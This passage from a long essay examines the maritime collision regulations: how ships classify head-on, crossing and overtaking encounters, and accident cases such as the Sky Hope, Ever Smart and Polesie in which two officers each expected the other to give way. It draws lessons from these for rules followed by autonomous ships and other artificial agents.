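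Kemp suggests that Grinstead might have chosen differently if the keep-to-starboard rule had been back in force, and regards "the ordinary practice of seamen" as the only real guidance the two masters had. But the official inquiry blamed the *Princess Alice* for breaking rule 29 of the Thames Conservancy, the body that managed the river, according to press reports reproduced in The Victorian Web's *The Board of Trade inquiry*. That rule required a vessel meeting another end-on to turn to starboard. It may not have been well known, and Royal Museums Greenwich adds that the inquiry told the Conservancy to publicise its rules better.

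But the two rules would have worked differently. The Conservancy's rule applied only once a master had recognised an end-on meeting, which is hard on a bend because each ship's heading keeps changing. If Kemp is right about the lights, Harrison first saw only red and Grinstead only green. Under the 1868 clauses, that was not an end-on meeting, at least at that moment. A rule to keep to the starboard side would have applied before either master saw the other ship, and neither would have had to classify the encounter.

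The tribunals did not agree on blame either. The coroner's jury faulted both ships, the *Bywell Castle* for stopping and reversing too late and the *Princess Alice* for doing neither, and asked for "proper and stringent rules" for steam traffic on the river. The first court to hear the civil case also blamed both, because of a wrong helm order on the *Bywell Castle* just before the impact, according to an extract from its judgment in *manoeuvring in the agony of the moment*. The Court of Appeal overruled it and held the *Princess Alice* solely to blame, according to an 1879 newspaper report in the archive Papers Past.

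### Keeping ships from meeting head-on

Colomb had wanted to abolish the head-on rule since 1866, when he and a fellow officer named Brent argued in *The Law of Port Helm* that the rule had caused more collisions than it prevented. As Crosbie summarises their view, ships that were truly end-on were in little danger. Without a compulsory turn, an officer would take the time to see which side of the other ship's bow the vessel was on, and would then steer so that the crossing rule applied. Crosbie also treats a head-on meeting as the limiting case of a crossing and thinks it needs no special rule, as long as each ship can tell instantly and accurately how the other is heading.

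Kemp similarly concludes from the record of collisions that rules requiring both ships to act are dangerous. Kemp writes that most collisions still involve ships that would have passed close but clear if neither had manoeuvred.

The abolitionists have difficulty with meetings that really are symmetrical, where Kemp's novices, who did not know the rule, split between starboard and port. Colomb and Brent would have let a small sideways difference decide the matter, but small differences are the ones two observers are most likely to read differently. The rule seems worth having for exact head-on meetings and harmful for many that are nearly head-on, and nobody has found a wording that reliably separates the two. Despite the criticism of the rule, Kemp concedes that no one could devise a better one.

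Governments chose to make such meetings rarer through traffic separation schemes, in which the authorities mark lanes on the chart and ships going in opposite directions use different lanes. Ships on the Great Lakes had followed separate routes for many years, and an 1898 agreement had separated eastbound from westbound traffic in the North Atlantic. Papers by a Belgian and a French navigator started a wider discussion in 1960, and a recommended scheme for the Dover Strait followed in June 1967. The 1972 rules included a rule on how ships should behave in such lanes.

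The lanes keep opposing ships apart in open water, as the keep-to-starboard rule does in a river. Each ship needs to know its own position accurately, but it doesn't have to agree with another ship about whether they are meeting end-on. Kemp describes a similar system in aviation, in which aircraft flew at different heights depending on their compass heading, so that no two at the same level had headings more than 90 degrees apart. This made encounters rarer and slower, which left more time to manoeuvre. Ships can't separate by height, so they have to use lanes, which take up sea room.

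Lanes also make crossing difficult. The 1972 rules required ships to cross at right angles, which Kemp considered an untested idea. They also forbade sailing vessels to impede power-driven ships following a lane. In a light wind, a sailing boat making less than six knots can hardly avoid impeding ships doing 20, so Kemp thought that strict obedience might stop it from crossing the Dover Strait at all. One suggestion was that crossing traffic should always give way to ships following a lane, so that priority would depend on the lanes marked on the chart. But when Kemp wrote in 1973, the markings only kept opposing streams apart.

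## How an encounter is classified, and how two ships can classify it differently

Traffic lanes make head-on meetings rarer, but ships still cross the lanes and meet outside them. Under the 1972 rules, an officer has to classify each meeting before knowing which ship must keep clear. The officer on the other ship classifies it separately, with a different view, and may reach a different answer.

### Six questions

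The classification comes down to six questions.

| Question | Rule | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a risk of collision? | 7 | Go on to the other questions |
| Is one ship coming up from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam? | 13 | The overtaking ship keeps clear |
| Are two motor ships meeting on opposite or nearly opposite courses? | 14 | Both turn to starboard |
| Are two motor ships crossing in any other way? | 15 | The ship with the other to starboard keeps clear |
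| Is one vessel disabled, restricted in its movements, fishing or sailing? | 18 | A motor ship keeps clear of it, unless that vessel is overtaking |
| Would obeying the rules cause immediate danger? | 2 | Depart from them as far as necessary |

Rules 13, 14, 15 and 18 apply only when the officers can see the other ship by eye. If two ships in fog have found each other only by radar, neither is the give-way or the stand-on vessel.

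Under Rule 7, officers must assume a risk of collision if they are in doubt, or if the compass bearing of an approaching ship "does not appreciably change". Briggs and Hamblen treat an unchanging bearing as conclusive proof of risk. But a changing bearing doesn't prove that the ships are safe, particularly if the other ship is large and close, because an officer takes the bearing of only one point on it. A ship 300 metres long, seen side-on from half a nautical mile, spans about 18 degrees of the officer's view, so the bearing of its bridge can change by several degrees while its bow is still on course to hit. From five nautical miles, the same ship spans less than 2 degrees.

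The overtaking sector begins 22.5 degrees behind a ship's beam, which is the direction straight out from its side, or 112.5 degrees from the bow. At night, an officer on a ship in that sector sees only the other ship's white sternlight and neither of its sidelights. Rule 13 overrides Rule 18, so a sailing yacht that overtakes a tanker must keep clear of it, although in other encounters the tanker would normally keep clear. An overtaking ship keeps this duty until it is past and clear, even if it moves into a position that looks like a crossing.

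The head-on rule is looser. *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (2021) quotes it as applying when a ship "sees the other ahead or nearly ahead". At night, seeing the other's masthead lights nearly in line or both its sidelights is enough. Unlike the 1868 clauses, this test depends only on what one officer sees, so it is easier to apply, but one officer may find a head-on situation where the other does not.

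Crossing covers every other meeting of two motor ships at risk of collision. Rule 18 then changes the roles if one vessel has less freedom to manoeuvre, which it must show with special lights or shapes. Rule 2 allows an officer to depart from these rules, but Briggs and Hamblen read it as applying only when the officer can show that obeying them would have caused immediate danger. They don't accept a general appeal to good seamanship as enough.

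### Moving a ship by five degrees

Suppose Ship A is heading north at 10 knots. Ship B is four nautical miles away on a bearing of 110 degrees, steering 329 degrees at 15 knots. If neither turns, the bearing stays the same and they collide in 29 minutes. B is 20 degrees behind A's beam, so they are crossing. A must keep clear because B is to its starboard.

If B is instead about a third of a mile further back, bearing 115 degrees from A and steering 332 degrees, the ships are still on course to collide, in 31 minutes. But B is now 25 degrees behind A's beam, which makes it an overtaking ship, so B must keep clear and A must keep its course and speed.

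At night, the officer on B has better evidence of this change than the officer on A. B's officer sees A's green sidelight in the first case and only its white sternlight in the second, while A's officer sees B's red light to starboard in both. A's officer therefore has to measure the angle, because the simple test for boaters, to give way to a red light on the starboard side, would give the wrong answer in the second case. By day, B's officer loses this advantage and has to judge A's heading from its appearance.

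The roles change in this way only when B approaches on A's starboard side. If B approached from behind on A's port side, B would have to keep clear whether it was overtaking or crossing, because in a crossing it would have A to starboard.

The rules don't specify the angle that separates a head-on encounter from a crossing. *Staying on Spec* (2026), a paper on monitoring whether autonomous ships obey the rules, sets it at 10 degrees either side of the bow. With that limit, if B approaches from 9 degrees to starboard of A's bow, both ships must turn to starboard. If B approaches from 11 degrees, A must keep clear and B must hold its course and speed. The change in classification matters less here than at the overtaking line, because A will probably turn to starboard in both cases. If the two officers disagree, B either turns to starboard as well or holds its course, and both are compatible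 with A's turn.

### Two officers who each expected the other to act

On 21 June 2004, the container ships *Hyundai Dominion* and *Sky Hope* collided in the East China Sea, in good visibility and with plenty of room to manoeuvre. The UK Marine Accident Investigation Branch's report, *Collision between Hyundai Dominion and Sky Hope in the East China Sea* (2005), gives both officers' accounts.

The *Sky Hope* was steering 091 degrees, almost due east, at 15.3 knots. At 07:20 its officer recorded the *Hyundai Dominion* six miles away on a bearing of 210 degrees. The overtaking sector began at 91 + 112.5 = 203.5 degrees, so by this reading the *Hyundai Dominion* was 6.5 degrees inside it and had to keep clear.

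The *Hyundai Dominion*, a much larger ship, was steering 036 degrees at 22 knots. Its officer saw the *Sky Hope* 45 degrees off the port bow and decided that the ships were crossing. Since the *Sky Hope* had the *Hyundai Dominion* to starboard, the *Sky Hope* had to keep clear.

Each officer therefore held course and waited for the other to act. They seem to have argued by radio about which rule applied, but neither changed course until 07:36, when the *Sky Hope*'s officer put the distance at 0.2 miles. The ships collided about two minutes later. Nobody was hurt.

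MAIB calculated from the ships' courses and speeds that the *Hyundai Dominion* must have approached on a bearing of about 173 degrees from the *Sky Hope*. That was slightly forward of the *Sky Hope*'s beam and 30 degrees outside the overtaking sector, so the ships were crossing and the *Sky Hope* should have given way. If the *Hyundai Dominion* had really been six miles away on a bearing of 210 degrees, it would have passed 3.6 miles behind the *Sky Hope*.

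The *Sky Hope*'s officer applied the definition correctly, but to a bearing that was 37 degrees out, so this was not a borderline case. MAIB could not determine how the officer got that bearing, but noted that both officers had worked longer than international limits allowed over the previous two days. The officer also reported that the bearing was unchanged ten minutes later, at a range of three miles. With the ships' courses and speeds, the bearing could have stayed constant as they closed only if it was 173 degrees, so checking the reported bearing against those courses and speeds would have exposed the mistake.

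*Collision Regulations*, from CHIRP, a confidential reporting scheme for mariners, describes a near miss that may have had the same cause. The reporter's ship was heading west near a major port, and another ship was converging from the south, heading west-north-west. Both were moving at 11 knots. The other ship had the reporter's ship to starboard, so it should have kept clear. Instead, its officer suggested by radio that the reporter turn to port, and asked which rule prevented this. The reporter slowed sharply and let the other ship pass ahead.

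CHIRP suggests the other officer may have thought the reporter's ship was overtaking, in which case each officer believed their own ship was the stand-on vessel. It adds that this happened in daylight, when there were no sidelights to help. If CHIRP is right, the other officer was also a long way from the boundary. Two ships converging at equal speeds on these courses would each be about 11 degrees forward of the other's beam. A ship in the overtaking sector can't be on a collision course with the ship ahead unless it is faster, so comparing speeds would have settled the question.

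The bridge team of the *F & K* made the opposite mistake before colliding with the fishing vessel *Jolly Roger*. According to the ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator, they noticed the *Jolly Roger* 20 minutes before the collision and wrongly assumed that they were overtaking it. This mistake ought to be safer, because an officer who believes that their ship is overtaking will expect to keep clear. But the team had not properly checked whether there was a risk of collision, which is the first question in classifying an encounter. The *Jolly Roger* was actually the give-way vessel, presumably because it wasn't fishing at the time, but its skipper was not keeping a lookout.

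### The *Ever Smart* and the *Alexandra 1*

In the Supreme Court case, the courts disagreed about which rules applied, even though they had an agreed electronic record of both ships' movements. The container ship *Ever Smart* was leaving Jebel Ali at night through a dredged channel about 370 metres wide. The tanker *Alexandra 1* was waiting beyond the channel's seaward end to take on the *Ever Smart*'s pilot. It was moving east-south-east at only 1 to 2.5 knots, with the *Ever Smart* on its starboard side. For the 23 minutes before the collision, the bearing between the ships did not appreciably change.

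If the ships were crossing, the tanker *Alexandra 1* had to keep clear. The trial judge held in 2017 that the crossing rule did not apply, for two reasons. The tanker's direction of travel had wandered between 81 and 127 degrees, so the judge considered it to be waiting, not on a defined course. It was also preparing to enter a narrow channel, where Rule 9 requires ships to keep to the starboard side, and applying the crossing rule as well could confuse officers with two sets of instructions. The Court of Appeal agreed in 2018 and adopted the phrase "it takes two to cross" from the tanker's lawyer.

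In 2021, all five Supreme Court justices who heard the case rejected both arguments. On the first, Briggs and Hamblen pointed out that Rule 15 does not mention a steady course. A ship can wander and still be on a steady bearing, because changes in its course can cancel out changes in either ship's speed. Officers can measure a bearing with a compass, but they may not notice that another ship has changed course, especially at night. A steady-course requirement would also leave some ships at risk of collision with no rule about which should keep clear. So neither ship has to be on a steady course for the crossing rule to apply. Once it applies, the stand-on ship must keep its course and speed.

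The crossing rule applies only if the crossing is reasonably apparent. Briggs and Hamblen discuss a wartime collision at Halifax, Canada, between the *Alcoa Rambler* and the *Norefjord*. The *Norefjord* was weaving through a crowded anchorage, and its hull came into view only a minute and a half before the collision. The rule would have required the *Alcoa Rambler* to give way, but it did not apply because the ship's officers could not have known in time that the ships were crossing.

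On the narrow channel, the answer depends on what the approaching ship is visibly doing:

- If it is passing across the entrance on its way elsewhere, the crossing rule applies.
- If it is waiting to enter, as the *Alexandra 1* was, the crossing rule still applies.
- If it is on its final approach and already adjusting its course to enter on the starboard side, the narrow-channel rule applies instead.

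The tanker's lawyers had argued that the crossing rule should stop applying as soon as a ship intended and was preparing to enter. The court objected that officers on the other ship can't see an intention. This seems the most useful part of the judgment for anyone designing rules for artificial agents, because an agent can't reliably apply a classification that depends on another agent's private plans.

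The *Ever Smart* also seemed to have conflicting duties. As the stand-on ship it had to keep its course and speed, but it had strayed to the port side of the channel, and Rule 9 required it to move back. The court resolved the conflict by interpreting that first duty to include whatever the ship must do to obey the other rules.

The courts' disagreement does not explain the collision itself. The *Ever Smart*'s master kept no lookout for the last six minutes, and the tanker's master had misunderstood a radio conversation and held back from turning into the channel. After the Supreme Court's ruling, Teare (2022), who had also been the trial judge, reduced the *Ever Smart*'s share of the blame only from 80% to 70%.

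The case is still good evidence that specialists can read the same rule differently. Teare described the earlier belief that a steady course was required as "conventional (but now mistaken) wisdom" and cited experienced judges who had shared it. Teare expects future cases to depend on whether a ship was on its "final approach", but would prefer to ask simply whether the ships were still crossing with a risk of collision, since a ship properly lined up to enter should pass the other port side to port side.

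### What the doubt clauses can settle

If officers are unsure whether there is a risk of collision, whether their ship is overtaking another, or whether a meeting is head-on, the rules require them to assume that the answer is yes.

Suppose again that B is approaching A from behind on the starboard side, close to the overtaking line. There are four possible combinations of beliefs.

| | B's officer thinks B is overtaking | B's officer thinks they are crossing |
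|---|---|---|
| **A's officer thinks B is overtaking** | B gives way | Both hold on |
| **A's officer thinks they are crossing** | Both give way | A gives way |

The doubt clause tends to move B's officer into the left-hand column. To see how much this helps, suppose each officer's estimate of the angle has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 degree. If B is exactly on the line and both officers trust their estimates, both ships hold on 25% of the time and both give way 25% of the time.

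Now suppose that B's officer treats any estimate within 3 degrees of the line as doubtful, and therefore assumes that B is overtaking. Wherever B is, the chance that both ships keep their course and speed is less than 0.5%. But if B is really 1.5 degrees on the crossing side of the line, both ships give way 87% of the time. The clause almost eliminates mutual insistence but makes mutual yield much more common. That is probably worthwhile if the officers have time to notice what the other ship is doing.

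The clause doesn't help an officer who is certain but wrong. It also applies only to the ship that may be overtaking. An officer who is unsure whether another ship is overtaking theirs or crossing has no matching instruction to assume a crossing. The *Sky Hope*'s officer had to judge whether the other ship was overtaking or crossing, so the clause would have offered no guidance even if the officer had been in doubt.

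The head-on clause works well when the alternative is a crossing, since A will probably turn to starboard anyway. It can be harmful when the ships would otherwise pass safely starboard side to starboard side, because the doubt clauses can make an uncertain officer turn across the other ship's path. Captain Drew described this problem in 1860, and the present rules have not removed it.

Briggs and Hamblen describe a collision in which the ships moved this way. The *Contship Success* and the *Selat Arjuna* were about to pass safely starboard to starboard when the *Contship Success* began turning to starboard in steps of 10 degrees. Briggs and Hamblen don't say why it turned. It rammed and sank the *Selat Arjuna*. Its side then argued that the turns had created a crossing in which the *Contship Success* was the stand-on vessel. The judge rejected this because the turns had not been clear enough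 to put the ship on a new crossing course.

That argument raises the question of whether a ship can gain priority by manoeuvring. Rule 13 prevents an overtaking ship from doing so, but Rule 15 has no similar clause. A summary by the law firm Kennedys, *admiralty court apportions liability under collision regulations crossing rules*, reports that the issue came up again in a later case. The *Wilforce*'s side argued that the *Western Moscow* could not rely on the crossing rule because it had created the crossing itself. The *Western Moscow*'s side replied that this argument was inconsistent with the *Ever Smart* judgment.

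### Vague words and exact numbers

The rules use vague words such as "appreciably", "nearly", "early" and "substantial" where they could use numbers. The usual defence is that no fixed number suits every ship and every sea. The same rules cover dinghies with outboard motors and tankers hundreds of metres long, and officers must be able to apply them without radar.

Teare's second judgment supports this defence. The judge's nautical assessors, experienced mariners who advise the court, thought the *Alexandra 1* should have passed at least three cables (about 550 metres) from the *Ever Smart* in open water. They accepted that ships might pass less than one cable apart in the channel, where they would be on opposite headings and probably have pilots on board. A single minimum distance would be either too small for open water or impossible to keep in the channel.

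Teare and the assessors also differed over how late the tanker could have acted and still have been "early". The assessors first thought the limit might be 10 minutes before the collision, then settled on 15, and Teare put it at about 13. The assessors had weeks to consider the question and a detailed record of both ships' movements, whereas officers have to decide at the time.

But this sort of disagreement does limited harm. If one officer thinks a give-way ship should turn 15 minutes before a collision and another thinks 13, they still agree about which ship should turn. Vague words seem acceptable when they govern how soon or how much a ship must act, but they are much more dangerous when they determine which ship must act, or whether either has to.

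By that standard, the exact angle in the overtaking rule is well placed. The head-on rule seems less precise than Briggs and Hamblen say, since it uses "nearly" three times. The vaguest important term is probably "risk of collision", which determines whether the officers have any duties to each other. It is also one of the hardest to replace with a number, for the reasons the assessors gave about passing distances.

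Exact numbers would not have prevented the disagreements in the two main cases. The overtaking line was already exact when the *Sky Hope*'s officer misjudged the bearing, and the *Ever Smart* courts disagreed about how two rules interact. Numbers help when two observers have the same measurements but interpret a word differently, which could easily happen with autonomous ships. If one program treats a ship within 10 degrees of the bow as head-on and another uses 5 degrees, they will classify a ship at 7 degrees differently, however good their sensors are. Neither program will classify the encounter as doubtful, so the doubt clauses will not apply.

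## What each side must do, and what happens when both yield or neither does

Two ships can collide even when their officers agree which one must keep clear, if either ship does its part badly. The ship that doesn't have to keep clear, called the stand-on ship, must at first hold its course and speed. But the other ship may never act, so the rules change the stand-on ship's duty as the two get closer.

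### Action that the other officer can see

Rule 16 requires the give-way ship to act early and substantially. Under Rule 8, any change of course or speed should be large enough for the other ship's officer to notice by eye or on radar, and officers should avoid "a succession of small alterations". They must keep checking that their action is working until the other ship is past and clear, and must slow down or stop if they need more time to think. Under Rule 15, a give-way ship in a crossing should also avoid passing ahead of the other ship if it can.

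Suppose Ship A is heading north at night and must give way to Ship B, which is to the north-east and heading west. B's officer can see A's green sidelight. If A turns 60 degrees to starboard, B's officer sees the green light go out and a red one appear, and knows at once that A is going to pass behind. If A makes the same turn in steps of 10 degrees, B's officer sees no change of colour until about the fifth step, and might meanwhile decide that A is doing nothing. An English judge said in 1949 that the give-way ship must "act handsomely", to leave the other ship in no doubt.

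The rules don't define "early". MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the collision between the bulk carrier Polesie* (2026) reviews court judgments and professional guidance and concludes that a give-way ship should generally act at least 12 minutes before the expected collision. It should pass at least a nautical mile ahead of the other ship or half a mile behind it. These figures vary with traffic, visibility and how well the ships can manoeuvre.

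### How the stand-on ship's duty changes

The same review gives rough times for the stages of Rule 17, which governs the stand-on ship.

| Minutes before collision | What the stand-on ship does |
|---|---|
| More than 9 | Keeps its course and speed |
| 9 to 5 | May act if the other ship plainly is not doing so |
| Less than about 5 | Must act once the other ship alone can no longer prevent a collision |

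Before acting in the middle stage, the stand-on officer should sound at least five short blasts on the whistle and give the other ship about three minutes to respond.

The duty to hold on prevents mutual yield, because only one ship manoeuvres. The final duty to act limits the damage from mutual insistence. The earlier permission to act also guards against mutual insistence, but it brings back some risk of mutual yield, since the give-way officer may finally act at the same moment.

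That permission was new in 1972 and relaxed the old duty to hold on until the last moment. The U.S. Coast Guard (1973) said the change let the stand-on ship act "somewhat earlier". *Some Comments on the Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea 1972* is more alarmed in tone, describing a change that "virtually abolishes the Stand-on Rule".

According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, early action had often worked well, but when both ships took it, they sometimes made a series of "cancelling maneuvers" that ended in an emergency or a collision. Britain and the International Chamber of Shipping still wanted a rule that let any ship take substantial action at long range if a risk of collision was likely to develop. The 1972 rules contain no such clause. Officers can manoeuvre freely before there is a risk of collision, but nobody has settled at what distance that risk begins.

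Rule 17 reduces the danger that the two ships' moves cancel out by restricting which way the stand-on ship turns. If that ship acts early in a crossing, as the rule permits, it should avoid turning to port for a ship on its port side. Suppose A and B are each a mile from where their tracks cross, are moving at the same speed, and can turn instantly. B's officer gives up waiting and turns 90 degrees. The result depends on what A does at that moment.

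| | A holds its course | A turns 90 degrees to starboard |
|---|---|---|
| **B turns to starboard** | They run parallel, 1.4 miles apart | They draw apart |
| **B turns to port** | They pass a mile apart | They collide |

Turning to port takes B behind A, which looks sensible to B's officer, but it fails if A then does what it should have done earlier. Livingstone, a captain, calls this the "fatal flaw" in turning to port for a small boat crossing from that side, because the boat may turn to starboard or stop at the very last second (*COLREGs*). If B turns to starboard, it is safe in either case.

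A mariner's near-miss report in the Nautical Institute's *Action by the Stand On Vessel* describes the safer choice. Two ships that should have given way were on course to hit the reporter's vessel, which could not manoeuvre freely. The reporter slowed down and turned to starboard ("in effect, I ran away"), and both ships passed safely down the port side. The reporter complained that the other ships could have avoided the problem by turning as little as 10 degrees.

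The boundaries between stages are hard to judge. An officer can only infer that the other ship is not acting from seeing no change, and a large ship may take a minute to show that it is turning. The last stage depends on what the other ship can still do, which an officer can only guess from its size and type. Even judges, who know when the collision happened, have put the start of the permission at different times. In one case it was about eight to ten minutes before the collision, and in another the judge accepted action at seven and a half minutes.

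### The *Polesie* and the *Verity*

Early on 24 October 2023, the *Polesie*, a 190-metre bulk carrier, was heading west across the German Bight at 11 knots. The *Verity*, a 91-metre cargo ship, was heading north-north-west at about 8 knots. It was dark, but visibility was good. The *Verity* had to keep clear because the *Polesie* was to its starboard. The times and distances below come from MAIB.

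| Time | Miles apart | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 04:10 | 6.4 | The *Polesie*'s equipment predicts a closest approach of 0.15 miles |
| 04:43 | 2.5 | The prediction is 0.11 miles, and neither ship has acted |
| 04:48 | 1.5 | The *Polesie* starts turning to port in small steps |
| 04:52:26 | 0.9 | The *Verity* starts a slow turn to starboard |
| 04:52:55 | 0.8 | The *Polesie* starts turning further to port |
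| 04:54:18 | 0.4 | The *Polesie*'s officer puts the rudder hard to starboard |
| 04:55:28 | 0 | The *Polesie* strikes the *Verity*'s starboard side |

The *Verity* sank about five minutes later, and five of its seven crew died.

For more than half an hour, both ships carried on as if the other would keep clear. Five minutes before the collision, the *Verity*'s officer told a traffic controller by radio that he planned to keep going and let the *Polesie* turn to port and pass behind. The *Polesie*'s planned route included a 17-degree turn to port. If it had turned on time, the *Verity* could have passed 0.7 miles ahead, still less than the mile that courts generally expect. But the *Polesie* reached its turning point at 04:44 and didn't turn until four minutes later, when the ships were already close.

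The *Polesie*'s officer never explained the delay. The officer wasn't tracking the *Verity* on radar and turned a total of 28 degrees in nine small autopilot adjustments. MAIB calculates that this cut the predicted passing distance from 245 metres to 86. The controller probably didn't notice that the *Polesie* was turning.

The encounter then changed from neither ship yielding to both yielding. The controller reminded the *Verity*'s officer of the duty to act, and the officer agreed to turn to starboard and pass behind the *Polesie*. The *Verity* took about another minute to start turning, and turned slowly. The *Polesie*'s officer, who had been told of this plan, replied that the ship would go "a little to starboard", but then turned further to port. Both ships were now turning towards each other, as in the bottom right-hand corner of the table for A and B.

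The German waterways authority and MAIB disagree about what the *Polesie* should have done next. A traffic supervisor saw it turning to port and urgently told its officer to turn to starboard instead. The officer obeyed, and the ships collided just over a minute later. In a report that MAIB reprints, the German authority defends the instruction, arguing that a stand-on ship should not turn to port. MAIB thinks the ships had already reached the last stage, when the *Polesie* could turn whichever way would best avoid a collision. Its reconstruction suggests that if the *Polesie* had kept turning to port, the ships would have missed each other by about 75 metres.

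MAIB's argument seems stronger, because the restriction on turning to port applies only to the earlier, optional stage. But 75 metres is a very small margin for a reconstruction, and nobody on either ship or ashore had time to work out which stage applied.

The two ships also differed in how late they could act. The *Verity*'s sister ship could turn 90 degrees in 56 seconds and stop from 10 knots in just over two minutes. The *Polesie* needed about two minutes for the same turn and more than eight to stop. The *Verity*'s officer could have had plenty of time to act when the *Polesie*'s officer had almost none. The German authority says small ships in the area often give way late for this reason, which makes it harder for a stand-on officer to tell whether a small ship will turn late or not at all.

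MAIB found no need to change the rules. That is reasonable, since the *Verity* had plenty of room to act at 04:43 and nothing in the rules discouraged it from doing so. But we know little about why either officer acted as they did. The *Verity*'s officer died, and the ship was too small to be required to carry a voyage recorder.

### The *Apache* and the *Serinah*

In the next case, each crew had a reason for expecting the other to move. On the afternoon of 25 April 2024, the *Apache*, a 274-metre tanker, was approaching a pilot station in the Firth of Clyde at about 9 knots. The *Serinah*, a 10-metre trawler, was towing its net in clockwise circles at 2.7 knots. Rule 18 required the tanker to keep clear of the trawler because it was fishing.

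According to MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the collision between the crude oil tanker* (2026), the trawler *Serinah* was in view from the tanker's bridge at 14:31, 4.4 miles away. At 14:40, when the vessels were 3.5 miles apart, the trawler began a turn that would take it across the tanker's bow. At 15:00 they were 0.8 miles apart. The deckhand steering the *Serinah* put the helm hard to starboard, but the net kept the trawler from turning much faster. The tanker's master asked the officer of the watch what the trawler was doing, and the officer didn't think it would try to cross ahead. The tanker held its course and speed until seconds before the collision, at about 15:03. The *Serinah* sank, but its crew of three survived.

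The tanker had about four miles of navigable water on each side. Its master was used to fishing boats coming very close and turning away at the last moment, and MAIB thinks this probably led the bridge team to expect the same again. The team may also have been unsure that the *Serinah* was fishing, because the shape it displayed was hard to see from a distance. But a safety leaflet issued with the report says the team recognised that the tanker had to give way.

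The deckhand on the *Serinah* expected the tanker to keep clear. He or she had no formal training in the collision rules, but someone on a safety course had said that all other vessels had to keep out of the way of a boat that was fishing. This was close enough to the written rule to settle which vessel should move first, but it left out the duty to act if the other vessel did not. The deckhand did not consider stopping or releasing the net.

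In Lewis's terms, two conventions may have been in use. The written one made the tanker give way, and the customary one made the small boat give way. The custom can sustain itself because each time a fishing boat dodges a tanker, the tanker's officers learn that they can safely keep their course and speed, and each time a tanker does so, the fishing crew learn that they had better dodge. When a tanker whose officers rely on the custom meets a fishing crew who rely on the written rule, neither gives way. If instead the officers followed the written rule and the fishing crew followed the custom, both would give way.

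A similar misunderstanding occurred in the same firth in October 2022. A pilot on the container ship *Erika Schulte* and the skipper of the fishing vessel *Fair Morn* each expected the other to keep clear, and the vessels passed only about 185 metres apart. In MAIB's *Apache/Serinah report and safety flyer published* (2026), Chief Inspector of Marine Accidents Andrew Moll concludes from such cases that compliance with the rules "cannot be assumed or guaranteed".

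The designer of an autonomous ship therefore needs to know more than the written rules, because other vessels may follow the custom. But a program that learned only from how ships usually behave could learn the tanker crew's mistake. The ship's program would need to predict that a fishing boat will probably turn away, and still give way to it.

### Slowing down in fog

When fog hides two ships from each other, neither is the stand-on vessel, and Rule 19 gives both the same duties. A ship that detects another by radar alone, and finds a risk of collision or a dangerously close approach developing, must act in ample time. It should avoid turning to port for a ship ahead of its beam, unless it is overtaking that ship, and should avoid turning towards a ship that is abeam or further back. If it hears a fog signal ahead and hasn't ruled out a risk of collision, or if it can't avoid a close approach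 to a ship ahead, it must slow to the minimum speed at which it can steer, and stop if necessary.

This is closer to the port helm rule of 1840 than to the modern crossing rule. Both ships act, and the limits on turning help keep their moves from cancelling out. But a ship that slows down can still spoil the other's plan, because it will no longer be where expected.

On 28 May 2003, the container ship *P&O Nedlloyd Vespucci* was heading down the English Channel at 25 knots in thick fog. The *Wahkuna*, a 14.5-metre yacht, was heading north across its path at 7.5 knots. Each crew detected the other vessel by radar when they were about six miles apart. The master of the *Vespucci* estimated that the yacht would cross 0.8 miles ahead and was content with that distance.

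That distance left a smaller margin than it suggests, because at 25 knots the ship would cover 0.8 miles in just under two minutes, while the yacht would move only about a quarter of a mile further from the ship's track. MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the collision between the container ship* (2003) puts the likely closest approach at 0.2 to 0.3 miles, but concludes that the yacht would have passed safely ahead if it had kept going.

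Instead, the yacht's skipper decided at about three miles that the yacht and the ship were on a collision course, slowed down, and then took the engine out of gear. Judging by eye from the radar screen, the skipper thought the ship would now pass 1.5 miles ahead, but slowing down had put the yacht in the ship's path. The skipper also wrongly believed that the yacht was the stand-on vessel, but a stand-on vessel should keep its speed.

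The ship's master saw the yacht slow suddenly and was too unsure of what it would do next to manoeuvre. The radar predicted that the vessels would pass 0.2 miles apart, but predictions for crossing vessels could be out by 0.7 miles and still meet the required standard. The ship smashed the first three metres of the yacht's hull and carried on because its master didn't know they had collided. The yacht sank, and its five crew spent five and a half hours in a liferaft before a ferry rescued them.

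Only the yacht yielded, so this was not a case of mutual yielding. The *Vespucci* could have avoided the collision by slowing down or turning boldly to starboard, and MAIB criticises its master for accepting such a close pass at high speed. But the yacht created the collision course by slowing down as a precaution. A substantial turn to starboard by the yacht would have been safer and easier for the *Vespucci*'s master to understand than a gradual loss of speed.

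### When agents can stop

With good brakes on a dry road, a car travelling at 30 km/h can stop within about 5 metres of the driver braking, which is roughly the car's length. The *Polesie* needed about 1.1 miles to stop, nearly 11 times its length, and the *Vespucci* needed 2.4 miles from full speed, about 16 times its length. A ship also loses steering as it slows, as the *Wahkuna* did.

When both sides yield, two cars can stop and try again, but two ships keep moving while each officer works out what the other has done, which leaves them less room for the next attempt.

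This difference affects how much a priority rule helps. In the game where two identical agents choose at random whether to go, each agent's payoff was −20 for a crash and only −1 when both yielded. Those figures suit cars better than ships. For ships, suppose the payoff when both yield is −10, because yielding often leaves them in danger. In equilibrium, each ship goes 35% of the time instead of 9%, since yielding is no longer a safe choice. They crash 13% of the time, and each averages −6.5. With a rule that reliably sends exactly one of them first, they average 0.5. The rule therefore gains each ship about 7 points, compared with 1.4 when both yielding causes only a delay. These figures depend on the invented payoffs, but agents gain more from settling their roles in advance when it is more dangerous for both to yield.

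Stopping protects an agent only if the others can then avoid it. The *Wahkuna* was almost stationary when the *Vespucci* hit it. A self-driving car that stops whenever it is unsure may be fairly safe in a narrow street, where the other car can stop too, but would be in much more danger in a fast motorway lane.

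## Signals, radio calls and machine negotiation

In most of the encounters described so far, each officer had to guess the other's next move by watching the other ship. Signals can reduce this guesswork. An officer can make an *announcement* of what their ship is doing, such as turning to starboard, which needs no answer. They can also make a *proposal* for how the two ships should pass, which takes effect only if the other officer agrees.

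### Whistle signals

When the *Princess Alice* sank in 1878, steamships in sight of each other had no prescribed whistle signals, according to Kemp. An international code began as voluntary in 1880 and became compulsory in 1897. Ships use its manoeuvring signals to announce a manoeuvre, while on American inland waters they use one and two blasts to propose one.

| Signal | International meaning | US inland meaning |
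|---|---|---|
| One short blast | I am turning to starboard | I intend to leave you on my port side |
| Two short blasts | I am turning to port | I intend to leave you on my starboard side |
| Three short blasts | My engines are going astern | My engines are going astern |

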